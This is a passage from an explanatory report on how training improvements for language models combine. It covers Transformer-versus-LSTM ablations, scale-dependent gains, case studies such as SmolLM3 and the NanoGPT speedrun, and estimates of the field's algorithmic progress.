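| With LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm | 109 |
| With GeLU instead of SwiGLU | 117 |
| With sinusoidal instead of rotary positions | 144 |
| With SGD instead of AdamW | 167 |
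| With post-normalisation instead of pre-normalisation | 187 |

Gundlach and colleagues then built a "Retro Transformer", which is close to the original 2017 design. It uses GeLU, sinusoidal positions, LayerNorm after each layer and a learning rate that decays with the inverse square root of the step number. It keeps AdamW, so the comparison excludes the optimiser's 1.67× gain. The separately measured efficiency gains from modernising the activation, positions and normalisation multiply to 1.17 × 1.44 × 1.87 × 1.09 = 3.43, and the schedule adds a few per cent. They therefore expected the modern recipe to be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but measured only 1.33×.

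The second comparison starts from the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory of what came before. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, while the prediction from multiplying the individual gains was 21.7 times. The prediction is about 2.7 times too high in both comparisons, mostly because of the same four components. Dividing the predicted 21.7 by 3.55 gives 6.1, and dividing the measured 7.9 by 1.33 gives 5.9, so both totals include a step of about 6× from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer.

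### Parts that need each other

Gundlach and colleagues describe the combined gains as sub-multiplicative. They measured these gains by removing parts of a finished recipe, and the removals predict a larger total gain than the parts produce together, which means the parts depend on one another. The result is therefore not evidence that the changes are redundant, or that a developer who has adopted two of them gets little from a third.

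The results of reverting each improvement separately show that their effects depend on one another. A modern Transformer with post-normalisation needs 187 units of compute, while the Retro Transformer, which has post-normalisation and three other outdated choices, needs only 133. A Transformer that is modern except for its sinusoidal positions needs 144, which is also more than the Retro Transformer. So adding the other old parts to a Transformer that already has post-normalisation or sinusoidal positions reduces the compute needed to train it. This is not true of GeLU, LayerNorm or the older schedule, since a Transformer with only one of those old parts needs less compute than the Retro Transformer.

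The researchers compare this to replacing a modern car's engine with one from a Model T. The old engine could run much worse than it used to, because the parts around it weren't designed to work with it. Judging progress in engines by that experiment would overestimate it, and the same would be true for every other part. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, interprets the result similarly, as a comparison between an old and a modern set of components that each worked particularly well together.

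Because the changes depend on one another, the gain a developer would have seen from each one depends on the order in which they were added. Historically, rotary encoding came last of the four main changes, in 2021. Adding it last completes the full recipe, so its gain at that step equals its ablation gain of 1.44×. All the steps together must multiply to 1.33×, so the earlier steps would have multiplied to 1.33/1.44, or about 0.92×. Someone who made those earlier changes without rotary encoding would have ended up with a slightly worse recipe than the one from 2017.

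Adding each change by itself to the Retro Transformer would have given even worse results. If the components interact only in pairs, the effects of the single additions would multiply to 1.33²/3.55, or about 0.5×. On average, the changes would have done harm when added alone, and researchers who tested them on the original Transformer would have had little reason to publish them. This is hard to reconcile with published results. Narang and colleagues found that SwiGLU and relative attention each helped an older baseline and that the two gains nearly added up, in models about 60 times larger. Either the components depend on each other this strongly only in very small models, or the 1.33× is too low.

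### How firm the 1.33× is

A footnote in the paper supports the second possibility. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to many runs of different sizes. If they instead read the compute from individual runs, the modern Transformer is 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The choice between these two methods changes most of the conclusions about stacking.

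| | Fitted curves | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|
| Modern over Retro, predicted from ablations | 3.55× | 3.55× |
| Modern over Retro, measured | 1.33× | 2.7× |
| Earlier changes together, if rotary encoding comes last | 0.92× | 1.9× |
| Product of the single additions, if only pairs interact | 0.5× | 2.1× |
| Modern over LSTM, measured | 7.9× | 5.9× |

With the individual runs, the prediction is only about 1.3 times too high. In the historical order, each change would have helped a little less when it was new than it appears to help now, and none would have made the recipe worse. This suggests that the changes still depend on one another, but only mildly.

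The individual runs are probably the better comparison. The researchers fitted curves for whole families of models, but not for any single component except the optimiser, so the 3.55× must come from individual runs too. Comparing it with the 1.33× from the fitted curves mixes two methods. The 1.33× is also an extrapolation, because the curves were fitted only to points from 10¹⁶ operations upwards and the modern Transformer's curve reaches 5.3 nats at about 10¹⁵. It is sensitive enough that rounding the published coefficients to three decimals leaves the ratio anywhere between about 0.7× and 1.4×.

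Uneven tuning could account for some of the remaining excess. For each single replacement, the researchers tried three learning rates, each 1.8 times the one before, and tried others only when the default was not the best. For the Retro Transformer, they tried eight rates at each of 11 model sizes and fitted a formula to the results. If the single replacements were less well tuned than the Retro recipe, each would seem more harmful than it is, and the product would be too high even for components that don't interact. Some old components might also need a different weight decay or warm-up, so retuning only the learning rate may make them look worse than they are.

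The appendix also describes the ablation baseline inconsistently, as identical to the modern Transformer, which has SwiGLU, and as having a GeLU activation. If the baseline did have GeLU, the 1.17× for SwiGLU comes from adding it alone, and the other figures come from removing improvements from a recipe without SwiGLU. This would matter little for a gain of 17%, but it makes the rule for reading ablations less exact.

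The models are extremely small, with a stated total of 3.6 million parameters. That total is consistent with a network of width 64, in which the embedding table for the 50,257-token vocabulary would take about 3.2 million parameters, leaving well under half a million for everything that processes text. The threshold of 5.3 nats is also the loss of a very weak model. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on the length of the text, and with 128 tokens at a time there is little distance to encode. Their estimate of 1.44× lies between two earlier ones they cite, 10 to 30% and 70%.

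Switching four components on or off gives 16 combinations. The researchers tested the model with all four on, with all four off, and with each one removed. Adding each component by itself to the Retro Transformer would take four more configurations and would show directly whether the changes help an old recipe. These tests would need little compute, since the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

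### A gain that grows with the training run

So far each gain has been a single number. To test whether the gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They gave each model 40 tokens per parameter, twice as many as in the ablations, so that no run would stop before it had used enough data. To the lowest loss that each family reached at each amount of compute, they fitted the same kind of curve as before:

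loss = 1.9 + A × C^α

The coefficient A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how quickly extra compute, C, reduces the loss.

| Model | Coefficient A | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | −0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | −0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | −0.067 |

The difference between the exponents −0.093 and −0.067 compounds as the loss falls. Cutting the removable part of the loss by a tenth takes about 3.1 times the compute on the Transformer's curve and (1/0.9)^(1/0.067), or about 4.8 times, on the LSTM's. Each such cut therefore multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's by about 1.55.

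At a loss of 5.3 nats, which is 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. Reducing the loss to 4.4 nats, or 2.5 above the floor, takes about 27 times the compute for the Transformer and about 98 times for the LSTM. The gap therefore grows by a factor of 3.6, consistent with the 29× that Gundlach and colleagues report at that loss. Extrapolating the curves to the compute typical of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gap of about 77×. A researcher who compared the two designs at one size would have measured a gain that was correct only at that size.

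The modern and Retro Transformers have nearly equal exponents, so their curves are almost parallel and the gain from the four changes is close to constant. The researchers infer that none of the four depends much on scale, but they tested the changes only as a group, so a growing gain from one could have offset a shrinking gain from another. If the small difference in exponents is real, the gain from all four grows by about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute and would double after seven such increases.

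The LSTM's slower progress may be partly due to how it handles long texts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as Transformers did, but did worse on later tokens. The short texts in the newer experiment should therefore favor the LSTM. However, the LSTM's training traced errors back through only 32 tokens, which may have kept it from learning longer patterns.

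The LSTM baseline is also dated. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer, after finding that two did worse at every size, and took most of their settings from a 2017 study. They didn't test later recurrent designs such as xLSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM performs competitively with a Transformer similar to Meta's Llama 2. xLSTM's compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a Transformer's grows with the square. The widening gap may therefore be specific to 2017-era LSTMs rather than true of recurrent networks in general. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more thorough tuning at every size could improve the LSTM's scaling, since the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers well.

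### Why there is no single number to multiply

Suppose a developer using the Transformer finds a change that halves its training compute at every size. At a fixed training budget, the improved Transformer performs like a plain one with twice the budget, so the change is worth 2× measured against the plain Transformer. Its value measured against the LSTM is the factor by which it raises the LSTM compute needed to match the Transformer. Because the LSTM improves more slowly with compute, that factor is 2^(0.093/0.067), or about 2.6. The two values differ even though the change doesn't interact with the Transformer at all.

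If the developer instead fixes the loss, the new change gives exactly a 2× gain on both measures, but the gain from the Transformer depends on the loss chosen. The Transformer and the new change together give a gain of about 16× over the LSTM at 5.3 nats and 58× at 4.4 nats. Multiplying gains is valid only when they are all measured at the same loss, and published gains rarely are.

The benefit of a change can depend on scale even when the change doesn't alter the exponent. The 2020 scaling paper recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model, so that ten times the compute gives about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about threefold, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching by assuming the Chinchilla loss formula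 is correct and using it to work out the loss under the older rule. The implied gain is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ operations, about 1.8× at 10²¹ and about 7× at 10²³, so developers who tested the two rules in small runs would have seen little difference.

The researchers then multiplied the gains together at the compute typical of 2023, about 10²² operations. Moving from an LSTM to a Transformer scaled by the older rule gives 352×, and rebalancing parameters and data gives 3.7×. The four smaller changes give roughly 1.3×, and mixture of experts gives 2×, a figure taken from the literature. The total is 3,360×, compared with a well-known estimate of 22,000× for progress between 2012 and 2023. If the four changes had multiplied to 3.55×, as the ablations predicted, the total would be about 9,000×. The total therefore depends less on how these changes interact than on the slope of the LSTM's curve.

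The estimated total depends heavily on that slope, which is uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* finds the scale-dependence argument persuasive overall but objects to extending results from LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ operations to training runs of 10²³, about a million times larger. It also reports that, according to the study's first author, the project was short of computing power. The measured gaps of 7.9× and 29× don't depend on the extrapolation to 10²³, and they show that the gain changes with scale within or near the tested range.

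The total for a fixed set of inventions also depends on how much compute the developer has. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) shows this with figures from the first version of the paper, which ran to 2025 and gave larger totals. The inventions between the LSTM and the modern mixture-of-experts Transformer are worth 21,400× if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155× if it stays at 10¹⁸ operations.

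### Other changes that depend on scale

Some gains that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant may not be. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts over an ordinary Transformer keeps growing with compute. One estimates a 7× advantage for runs of 10²² operations, and the other 20× for runs of 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but neither fits a constant 2×. The article also cites work in which filtering the training data helps small runs but loses its value in large ones. A developer who combined the two would therefore see mostly the gain from filtering in a small run and mostly the gain from mixture of experts in a large one, even if the two interacted the same way in both.

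Optimisers may also differ more than the tiny runs suggest. Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD and AdamW gave similar exponents, although SGD was noticeably less stable. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that optimisers with similar results at small scale performed very differently on larger models. Some did relatively worse, while two new ones, ADANA and DANA-STAR-MK4, increased their lead over AdamW to about 1.4×. When Wen and colleagues retested optimisers, Muon's lead shrank from about 1.3× to 1.1× as models grew. Muon's gain at one size is therefore a poor guide to its gain in a recipe for a much larger model.

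Researchers now look for such changes on purpose. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests several, including growing a smaller model into a larger one. Usually each larger model in a series is trained from scratch, which wastes the compute spent on the smaller ones. The advantage over an ordinary Transformer increases with compute and reaches 1.55× at 10²⁰ operations for the best variant. This exceeds most of the single gains in the Retro experiment, but a small-scale test could have missed it.

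The low share of scale-independent gains measured in the Transformer's history may also partly reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found algorithms suited to large runs because they were scaling up their compute. With fixed compute, they might have found more changes that help small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent.

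The compute needed to reach a given loss also doesn't capture much of what the smaller changes were meant to improve. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and the newer schedules barely reduced the operation count but made training more stable. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, the September 2026 post that describes the grid of recipes and text collections, argues that model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, since bigger runs can fail when gradients become unstable or memory runs out. A change that prevents such a failure has no finite compute-equivalent gain in a run that would otherwise break down, but its gain may be negligible in a model of 3.6 million parameters.

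## Combined recipes in practice and public training-speed records

Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a finished recipe to measure how much each contributed. Teams building a model for use work in the opposite direction, adding promising changes one after another. Their reports show how much of the expected gain remained in the complete recipe and which changes they dropped.

### Five changes to a copy of GPT-2

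A small case with published numbers comes from Thomas, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32j*. Thomas trained a 163-million-parameter copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 3.26 billion tokens per run. His baseline had a loss of 3.692 nats on a test text, and five changes each lowered it:

- gradient clipping, which limits the size of unusually large updates, by 0.013
- attention bias, which adds learned constants to the attention calculation, by 0.022
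- cutting weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01, by 0.049
- removing dropout, by 0.050
- raising the peak learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.0014, with a warm-up and a gradual decay, by 0.090

The five gains sum to 0.224 nats. Each of the remaining 26 combinations would have cost about $50 to test, so Thomas trained only three. In the table below, each row adds changes to the row above.

| Recipe | Loss | Gain over baseline | Sum of the separate gains |
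|---|---|---|---|
| New learning-rate schedule | 3.602 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| With gradient clipping and no dropout | 3.590 | 0.101 | 0.153 |
| With lower weight decay | 3.578 | 0.114 | 0.202 |
| With attention bias | 3.604 | 0.087 | 0.224 |

The best combination used four of the changes and kept 56% of their summed gains. Fully independent savings would have reduced loss by about 0.194 nats, assuming a floor of 1.9 nats, which is only slightly less than the sum. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Thomas had earlier found that changing the seed after initialising the model gave a standard deviation of 0.0087 nats. At that level, the shortfall of 0.088 nats is nearly three times the combined noise in the measurements used to calculate it.

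Thomas's guesses about which changes would overlap were only partly right. He thought gradient clipping and removing dropout would be fairly independent of the other changes. Separately they gained 0.063 nats, but adding both to the new learning-rate schedule gained only 0.012 nats.

He expected weight decay and the learning rate to interact strongly, and was surprised that lower weight decay still helped under the new schedule. He suggests this may be because AdamW treats weight decay separately. However, the gain fell from 0.049 nats to 0.0125, which is about the size of the noise in a difference between two runs. AdamW still shrinks each parameter at every step by an amount proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, so the two settings remain linked. Lowering weight decay and removing dropout also weaken regularisation, so their gains may overlap.

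Attention bias raised the loss by 0.027 nats when Thomas added it to the other four changes, leaving the full set slightly worse than the learning-rate schedule alone. He suspects that the bias and the schedule both make training more stable and interfere with each other. The increase could also be due to chance, because adding the bias changes the model's initial weights. Thomas had found that varying these weights produced about twice as much variation as varying the rest of the run. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.025 nats, so the 0.022 improvement from the bias alone and the 0.027 increase in combination could both be noise.

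The computer also affected how well the changes stacked. Thomas (2026, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32k*) retrained the baseline and the four-change recipe on a home graphics processor, with the same batch size and starting weights. The baseline's loss differed from the cloud result by 0.008 nats, but the four-change recipe's loss was 0.040 nats lower at home. Compared with the home baseline, the recipe gained 0.146 nats, or 72% of the sum of the separate gains. The share for these four changes could therefore be anywhere from about half to three quarters. The 0.040-nat difference between machines is also larger than the gain from either clipping or bias alone.

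Moving the baseline to larger batches in the cloud lowered the loss more than the whole set of changes did. Before these experiments, Thomas had trained the model at home with six text sequences per batch and reached a loss of 3.944. The cloud machine allowed batches of 96, and the loss fell to 3.692, an improvement of 0.252 nats. The home baseline later reached 3.684 by accumulating gradients over 16 small batches before each update, which suggests that the batch size, not the machine, produced the improvement.

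### How Hugging Face assembled SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the same kind of work on a much larger budget. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI models, trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 11 trillion tokens. Its team tested each change against a baseline and added each one that passed to the baseline for the next test. To pass, a change had to improve the model or bring another benefit, such as lower memory use or more stable training, without doing unacceptable harm.

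This procedure adds changes one at a time, and the team tried well-established ones first. If there is enough compute, the team also recommends removing each change from the final set as a further check. Most of the early tests trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight GPUs.

| Change | Evidence before the main run | Used in SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|
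| Sharing one table between input and output tokens | A 1.2-billion-parameter model matched a 1.46-billion one without sharing on all but one benchmark | Yes |
| Grouped-query attention | Matched full attention while using less memory | Yes |
| Document masking, which stops tokens attending to unrelated texts in the same sequence | Almost no difference on short texts | Yes, because it speeds up training on long ones |
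| No position encoding in every fourth layer | No clear difference on short texts | Yes, to help with long ones |
| No weight decay on the token tables | No clear difference | Yes |
| Z-loss, a penalty on very large output scores | No clear difference | No, because the code slowed training |
| QK-norm | Published evidence of harm on long texts | No |
| Muon | Beat AdamW at 1 billion parameters when well tuned | No, because training diverged more often at 3 billion |

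Few of the accepted changes were supposed to lower the loss. For example, Hugging Face's model announcement, *SmolLM3*, lists memory savings as the benefit of grouped-query attention. The question for such a recipe is whether changes that are harmless separately are also harmless together. The team trained one model with document masking, some position encodings removed, and no weight decay on the token embeddings. Its loss and benchmark scores were almost identical to the baseline's.

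That is reassuring for short texts, but the 1-billion-parameter tests did not include the long-text benchmark, and Bertsch and colleagues found that small drawbacks in attention can add up to large ones on long texts. Hugging Face planned for long texts from the start, after struggling to extend SmolLM2's context length late in training, and reports that this worked.

Some advice from other groups also did not carry over to the team's model. Earlier work had recommended making a quarter of the training data computer code, because code seemed to improve general reasoning as well as programming. In the SmolLM3 tests, 25% code clearly lowered scores on English benchmarks. Those scores were no better with 10% code than with none, but the team kept the 10% because it wanted the model to write code. In past projects, the team had tried two automatic methods for choosing the data mixture, including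 RHO loss, and neither beat careful manual tests.

Hugging Face's rule is that a change that hurts in small tests can be ruled out, while one that helps needs a longer test before adoption. Muon's instability at 3 billion parameters supports requiring the longer test. Ruling out changes based on small tests is riskier, because it would reject a change that hurts small models but helps large ones, or one that works only in combination with another change not yet in the baseline.

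### What broke in the full run

Several faults appeared only when the team launched the full training run on 384 graphics processors. Training was slow, partly because the shared storage system kept evicting parts of the 24-terabyte dataset. The team moved the data to each machine's local disks, but the slowdowns continued because the data loader built an index that grew with the planned number of steps. This problem had been barely noticeable in short tests. A replacement loader restored the speed but made the loss noisier, because it read long documents in order and a single poor-quality file could fill a batch. The team fixed this by shuffling the data in advance.

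A subtler fault went unnoticed until about a trillion tokens into the run. By then, SmolLM3 was performing worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage, although it was larger and had better data. SmolLM3 was too big for one processor, so the training code split each layer's weights across two. It gave both halves the same random seed, which made their starting values correlated. Hugging Face confirmed the fault by training a smaller model with and without the split, then corrected the seeds and restarted the run.

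The 3-billion-parameter tests had not revealed this fault because every configuration shared it. A shared fault can still bias a comparison between two recipes if it harms one more than the other. Hugging Face says the seed error may explain why Muon diverged more often at 3 billion parameters, but it has not confirmed this. If the error is the explanation, the team rejected Muon because of how it interacted with a bug.

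Checking changes this carefully takes a lot of compute. The team ran more than 100 ablations, which together with debugging used 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. The team says the tests also saved time when things went wrong. It had already checked nearly every other difference from SmolLM2, so it traced the seed error within a day of noticing the poor scores.

### Two fixes for one unstable model

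After pretraining, developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for answers that pass an automatic check. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes two fixes that seemed likely to stack because they acted on different parts of the system.

The model was a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, trained on maths problems. The standard method, GRPO, compares the probability that the current model gives each token of an answer with the probability under the slightly older version that wrote it. A small update can send a token to a different expert, which makes its probability jump and destabilises training. Verma tried two remedies:

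- GSPO calculates the ratio over the whole answer, so one rerouted token matters less.
- JITTER adds random noise to the router during training, so that it does not rely too heavily on a few experts.

The combined run's score on held-out problems rose from 0.508 at step 40 to 0.653 at step 70, then levelled off at 0.652. Verma concludes that the two fixes stack and ranks the combination first on this measure. But GSPO alone reached the highest peak reward in training, 0.617, and the combination ranked fourth of five, ahead only of the standard method.

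The fourth-place ranking is not reliable evidence of interference, because the analysis behind it used a log that stopped near step 49 of the 81-step combined run. The evidence that the fixes stack is also weak. Verma's rankings suggest that the combination learned faster on held-out problems, but they don't show that it ended up better. Its best validation score was only 0.003 above the 0.650 that JITTER alone reached elsewhere in Verma's experiments, and that difference is too small to establish an improvement.

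Verma stopped the combined run at around step 50 because its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, had fallen below a set limit. When the run resumed, its validation score rose from 0.586 to 0.653. Low entropy had been a warning of collapse in other runs, but here the model was still improving. A stopping rule that suits single changes can therefore end a good combined run too early.

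### The NanoGPT speedrun

*Cramming* tested how good a model could be trained on fixed hardware in a fixed time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest started by the researcher Keller Jordan, contestants try to reach a fixed model quality on fixed hardware in the shortest time. In the main track, they start from code for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and must reach a loss of 3.28 nats on held-out text from FineWeb, a large web dataset, using eight Nvidia H100 processors. Anyone can submit a faster version of the current code, so each record builds on the ones before it.

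METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors in the contest between May 2024 and March 2026. These cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speed-up. Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), a repost of a researcher's message from June, reports a further cut from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, making training about 35 times as fast as when the contest began.

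METR used an AI coding tool to help sort the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7× speedup, techniques that contributors had adapted gave 3.0×, and ideas invented in the speedrun gave 1.6×. METR also judged how novel each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a library, produced about 21× of the 31× total speedup, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ideas.

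| Record | Change | Type of idea |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Muon | Invented, breakthrough |
| 7 | An upgrade to version 2.5 of PyTorch, the training software | Shallow |
| 11 | Shortcut connections borrowed from an image network | Adapted |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a faster attention library, which gave a 30% speed-up | Relatively shallow |
| 18 | A lower limit on the model's output scores | Shallow |
| 58 | Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention | Invented |
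| 62 | Extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, added at each layer | Deep |

The factors 6.7, 3.0 and 1.6 multiply to about 32, close to the total speedup. This does not show that the ideas are independent, because the factors in any sequence of successive records multiply to the total. The order in which ideas were added also affected the factors. The first 20 records mostly brought the old GPT-2 code up to date with published research, so the imported ideas were measured against a weak baseline. A third of the later records used newly invented ideas, which had to improve a recipe that was already fast.

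*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes from one stretch of the contest. Ten changes to the model or its training, such as batches of varying size and an attention window that changes during training, saved about 19 seconds in total, roughly two thirds of the estimated saving. Six engineering changes, such as loading data in the background, saved about 9 seconds.

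The split is uncertain because contributors often bundled changes. One submission, for example, included work on document alignment, work on the attention window and a new attention library, which are listed as three separate savings. A saving of a given number of seconds is also a larger share of a shorter run. Removing a fixed 1.5 seconds of overhead would cut the original 45-minute run by less than 0.1%, but an 80-second run by about 2%.

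*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* applies the speedrun format to models that make predictions from tables of data, using a single processor. The best record cut training time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speedup. It used 22 times fewer training datasets, and the remaining factor of about 3.7 must come from spending less time on each one.

### What a record race hides

A speed record is strong evidence that a particular set of changes works together on the contest's hardware and reaches the target. METR points out that the record history leaves out failed ideas. A contributor may have tried fifty changes to find one that helped, and some of the failures may have worked on the original code but clashed with later additions. Since nobody records these failures, the contest cannot show how often good ideas fail to stack.

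The race also gives contributors little reason to check whether earlier changes still help, because they can set a record by beating the latest time without removing each change to test it. METR reports that an AI system named Station found that the compiled record code had been ignoring a setting for the size of the attention window, which human contributors had missed for months.

Noise matters more as the improvements get smaller. The average record made training about 4.6% faster. On the loss curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to a different model, a 4.6% saving in compute at 3.28 nats corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.006 nats. Seed noise in small language models is about the same size, so a single lucky run could make a change with no benefit look like a record.

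Contributors also tune everything to one target. A recipe that reaches 3.28 nats in under 80 seconds may include settings that help only in very short runs, and METR warns that training 124 million parameters probably differs greatly from training more than 100 billion. Muon also helped in much larger models, although careful retests found a modest advantage over AdamW. The contest has a second track with a lower target of 2.92 nats and a larger starting model, so entering the same change in both would give a limited test of whether it still helps at a different scale.

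### Small improvements found by AI agents

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent search for improvements to nanochat, his code for training a small language model. The agent edited the training program and trained a model for up to five minutes. If the loss fell, it kept the edit and used the new program as the baseline for the next test. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes.

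Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model with 24 layers instead of 12. According to Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%. If the changes contributed equally, each cut training time by about 0.6%.

The gain on the larger model is better evidence that at least some of the changes help, because the agent did not use that model to select them. If none of the 700 edits had any effect and the agent kept those that beat the baseline by at least two standard deviations, it would still keep about 16 by chance.

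*Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) describes the 20 improvements as additive, and Schmid says that all of them transferred to the larger model. The published total of 11% is not enough to confirm either claim. The agent's search was also a ladder, with each change tested on top of the earlier ones, so the gains on the small model add up by construction. A test of additivity would have to try each change alone on the original code. A few strong changes could also account for the whole 11% on the larger model, so checking that all 20 transferred would mean removing each one from it separately. Schmid also notes that the experiment was not a controlled study.

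The list of changes suggests that much of the gain came from repairing the baseline. The agent found that attention was spread too thinly because QK-norm lacked a multiplier, that one set of parameters had no regularisation, and that the AdamW settings and initialisation were poor. Karpathy had already tuned nanochat by hand and considered it in good shape. Other developers will gain from these repairs only if their own recipes have the same faults.

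Some of the edits may also suit short runs better than long ones. Garry's List shows the results of another nanochat search, where the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments. They include a batch half the size, a longer final decay of the learning rate, higher learning rates for the token tables and a much narrower attention window. According to the chart's label, a smaller batch gives the model more updates in five minutes. In a long run the model gets plenty of updates anyway, so the best batch size may differ.

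METR counts four speedrun records that credit an AI agent alongside a person, and classes none of them as deep. It adds that recent human records look similar, that four cases are too few for a comparison, and that nobody has published how many failed attempts or how much compute went into them. Prime Intellect, an AI company, released about 10,000 run logs from its own agents' attempts at the speedrun. It found that the agents were very good at tuning optimisers and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

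## What stacking implies for the pace of AI progress

The nanochat searches and the NanoGPT speedrun track progress on one small recipe. Forecasts of AI progress rely on field-wide estimates of how much less compute is needed each year to reach a given level of performance. Researchers derive most of these estimates by comparing old and new models, without testing any particular change.

### Estimating progress without testing changes

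The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard test texts, from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. For 231 of the models they knew the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. They used these to fit a formula:

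loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the model's publication date in years. The exponential terms represent algorithmic progress. A model from a later year behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it does. The fitted rates a and b are how fast these effective amounts grow. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b.

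In the preferred version of the formula, effective compute doubled every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), or a little under 3× a year. For example, if a 2023 model matched the loss of a 2020 model using 1/23 of the compute, the compute requirement would have halved about four and a half times in three years, or once every eight months.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×. Later papers, including one by Gundlach and colleagues, often give this figure for 2012–2023, the period the models cover. Spreading the gain over eleven years instead of nine lowers the annual rate from 3× to 2.5×. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and they did not observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data.

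Their estimate is a residual, the part of the improvement that larger models and datasets don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares it to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output left over after counting labour and capital. A residual already includes the effects of stacking. If two changes overlap, models that use both show only the smaller joint gain, so imperfect stacking is no reason to lower the 3×. But it does take more discoveries to reach 3× than multiplying their separate gains would suggest.

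The residual also includes better training data, which Ho and colleagues could not separate from better algorithms. The formula assumes that progress is a smooth exponential and that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In a February 2026 reassessment for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the study's first author, called the second assumption clearly false. He cites the economist Parker Whitfill's argument that the error could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

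### Many small multipliers

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers" (quoted by Steve Byrnes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). He says most are about 1.2×, some are about 2×, and once in a while one is about 10×. He guesses that together they now amount to about 4× a year, up from the 1.68× a year that his team estimated in 2020. The earlier figure probably comes from Hernandez and Brown, who reported a 44× gain over seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

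The number of discoveries needed for a 4× compute-equivalent gain in a year depends on how well they stack. This is easy to calculate with the logarithm of each gain, or log-gain, because when gains multiply, their log-gains add. Ten changes of 1.2× each give 6.2× if all of their log-gain survives when a developer combines them. If half survives, they give the square root of 6.2, or about 2.5×.

| Share of the log-gain that survives | Total from ten 1.2× changes | Number of 1.2× changes needed for 4× |
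|---|---|---|
| All | 6.2× | About 8 |
| Three quarters | 3.9× | About 10 |
| Half | 2.5× | About 15 |
| A quarter | 1.6× | About 30 |

These shares are illustrative, and no study has measured the real share in the largest models. In small models, Sengupta's five changes together kept about three quarters of their separate gains, and Thomas's best recipe kept between 56% and 72%. Those are shares of the drop in loss, which is nearly proportional to log-gain when gains are modest. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9×, about two thirds of their predicted 21.7× on a log scale. But that prediction came mostly from ablations, so the comparison doesn't show how much gains from changes added one at a time shrink in combination.

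The discount also depends on how a company measures its multipliers. If it tests each change on top of the previous ones, eight changes of 1.2× give 4.3×, apart from noise and the selection of lucky results. But if eight teams each test a change against last year's recipe, their gains may overlap. If half the combined gain remains on a log scale, the total is 2.1×. Amodei's description fits either method.

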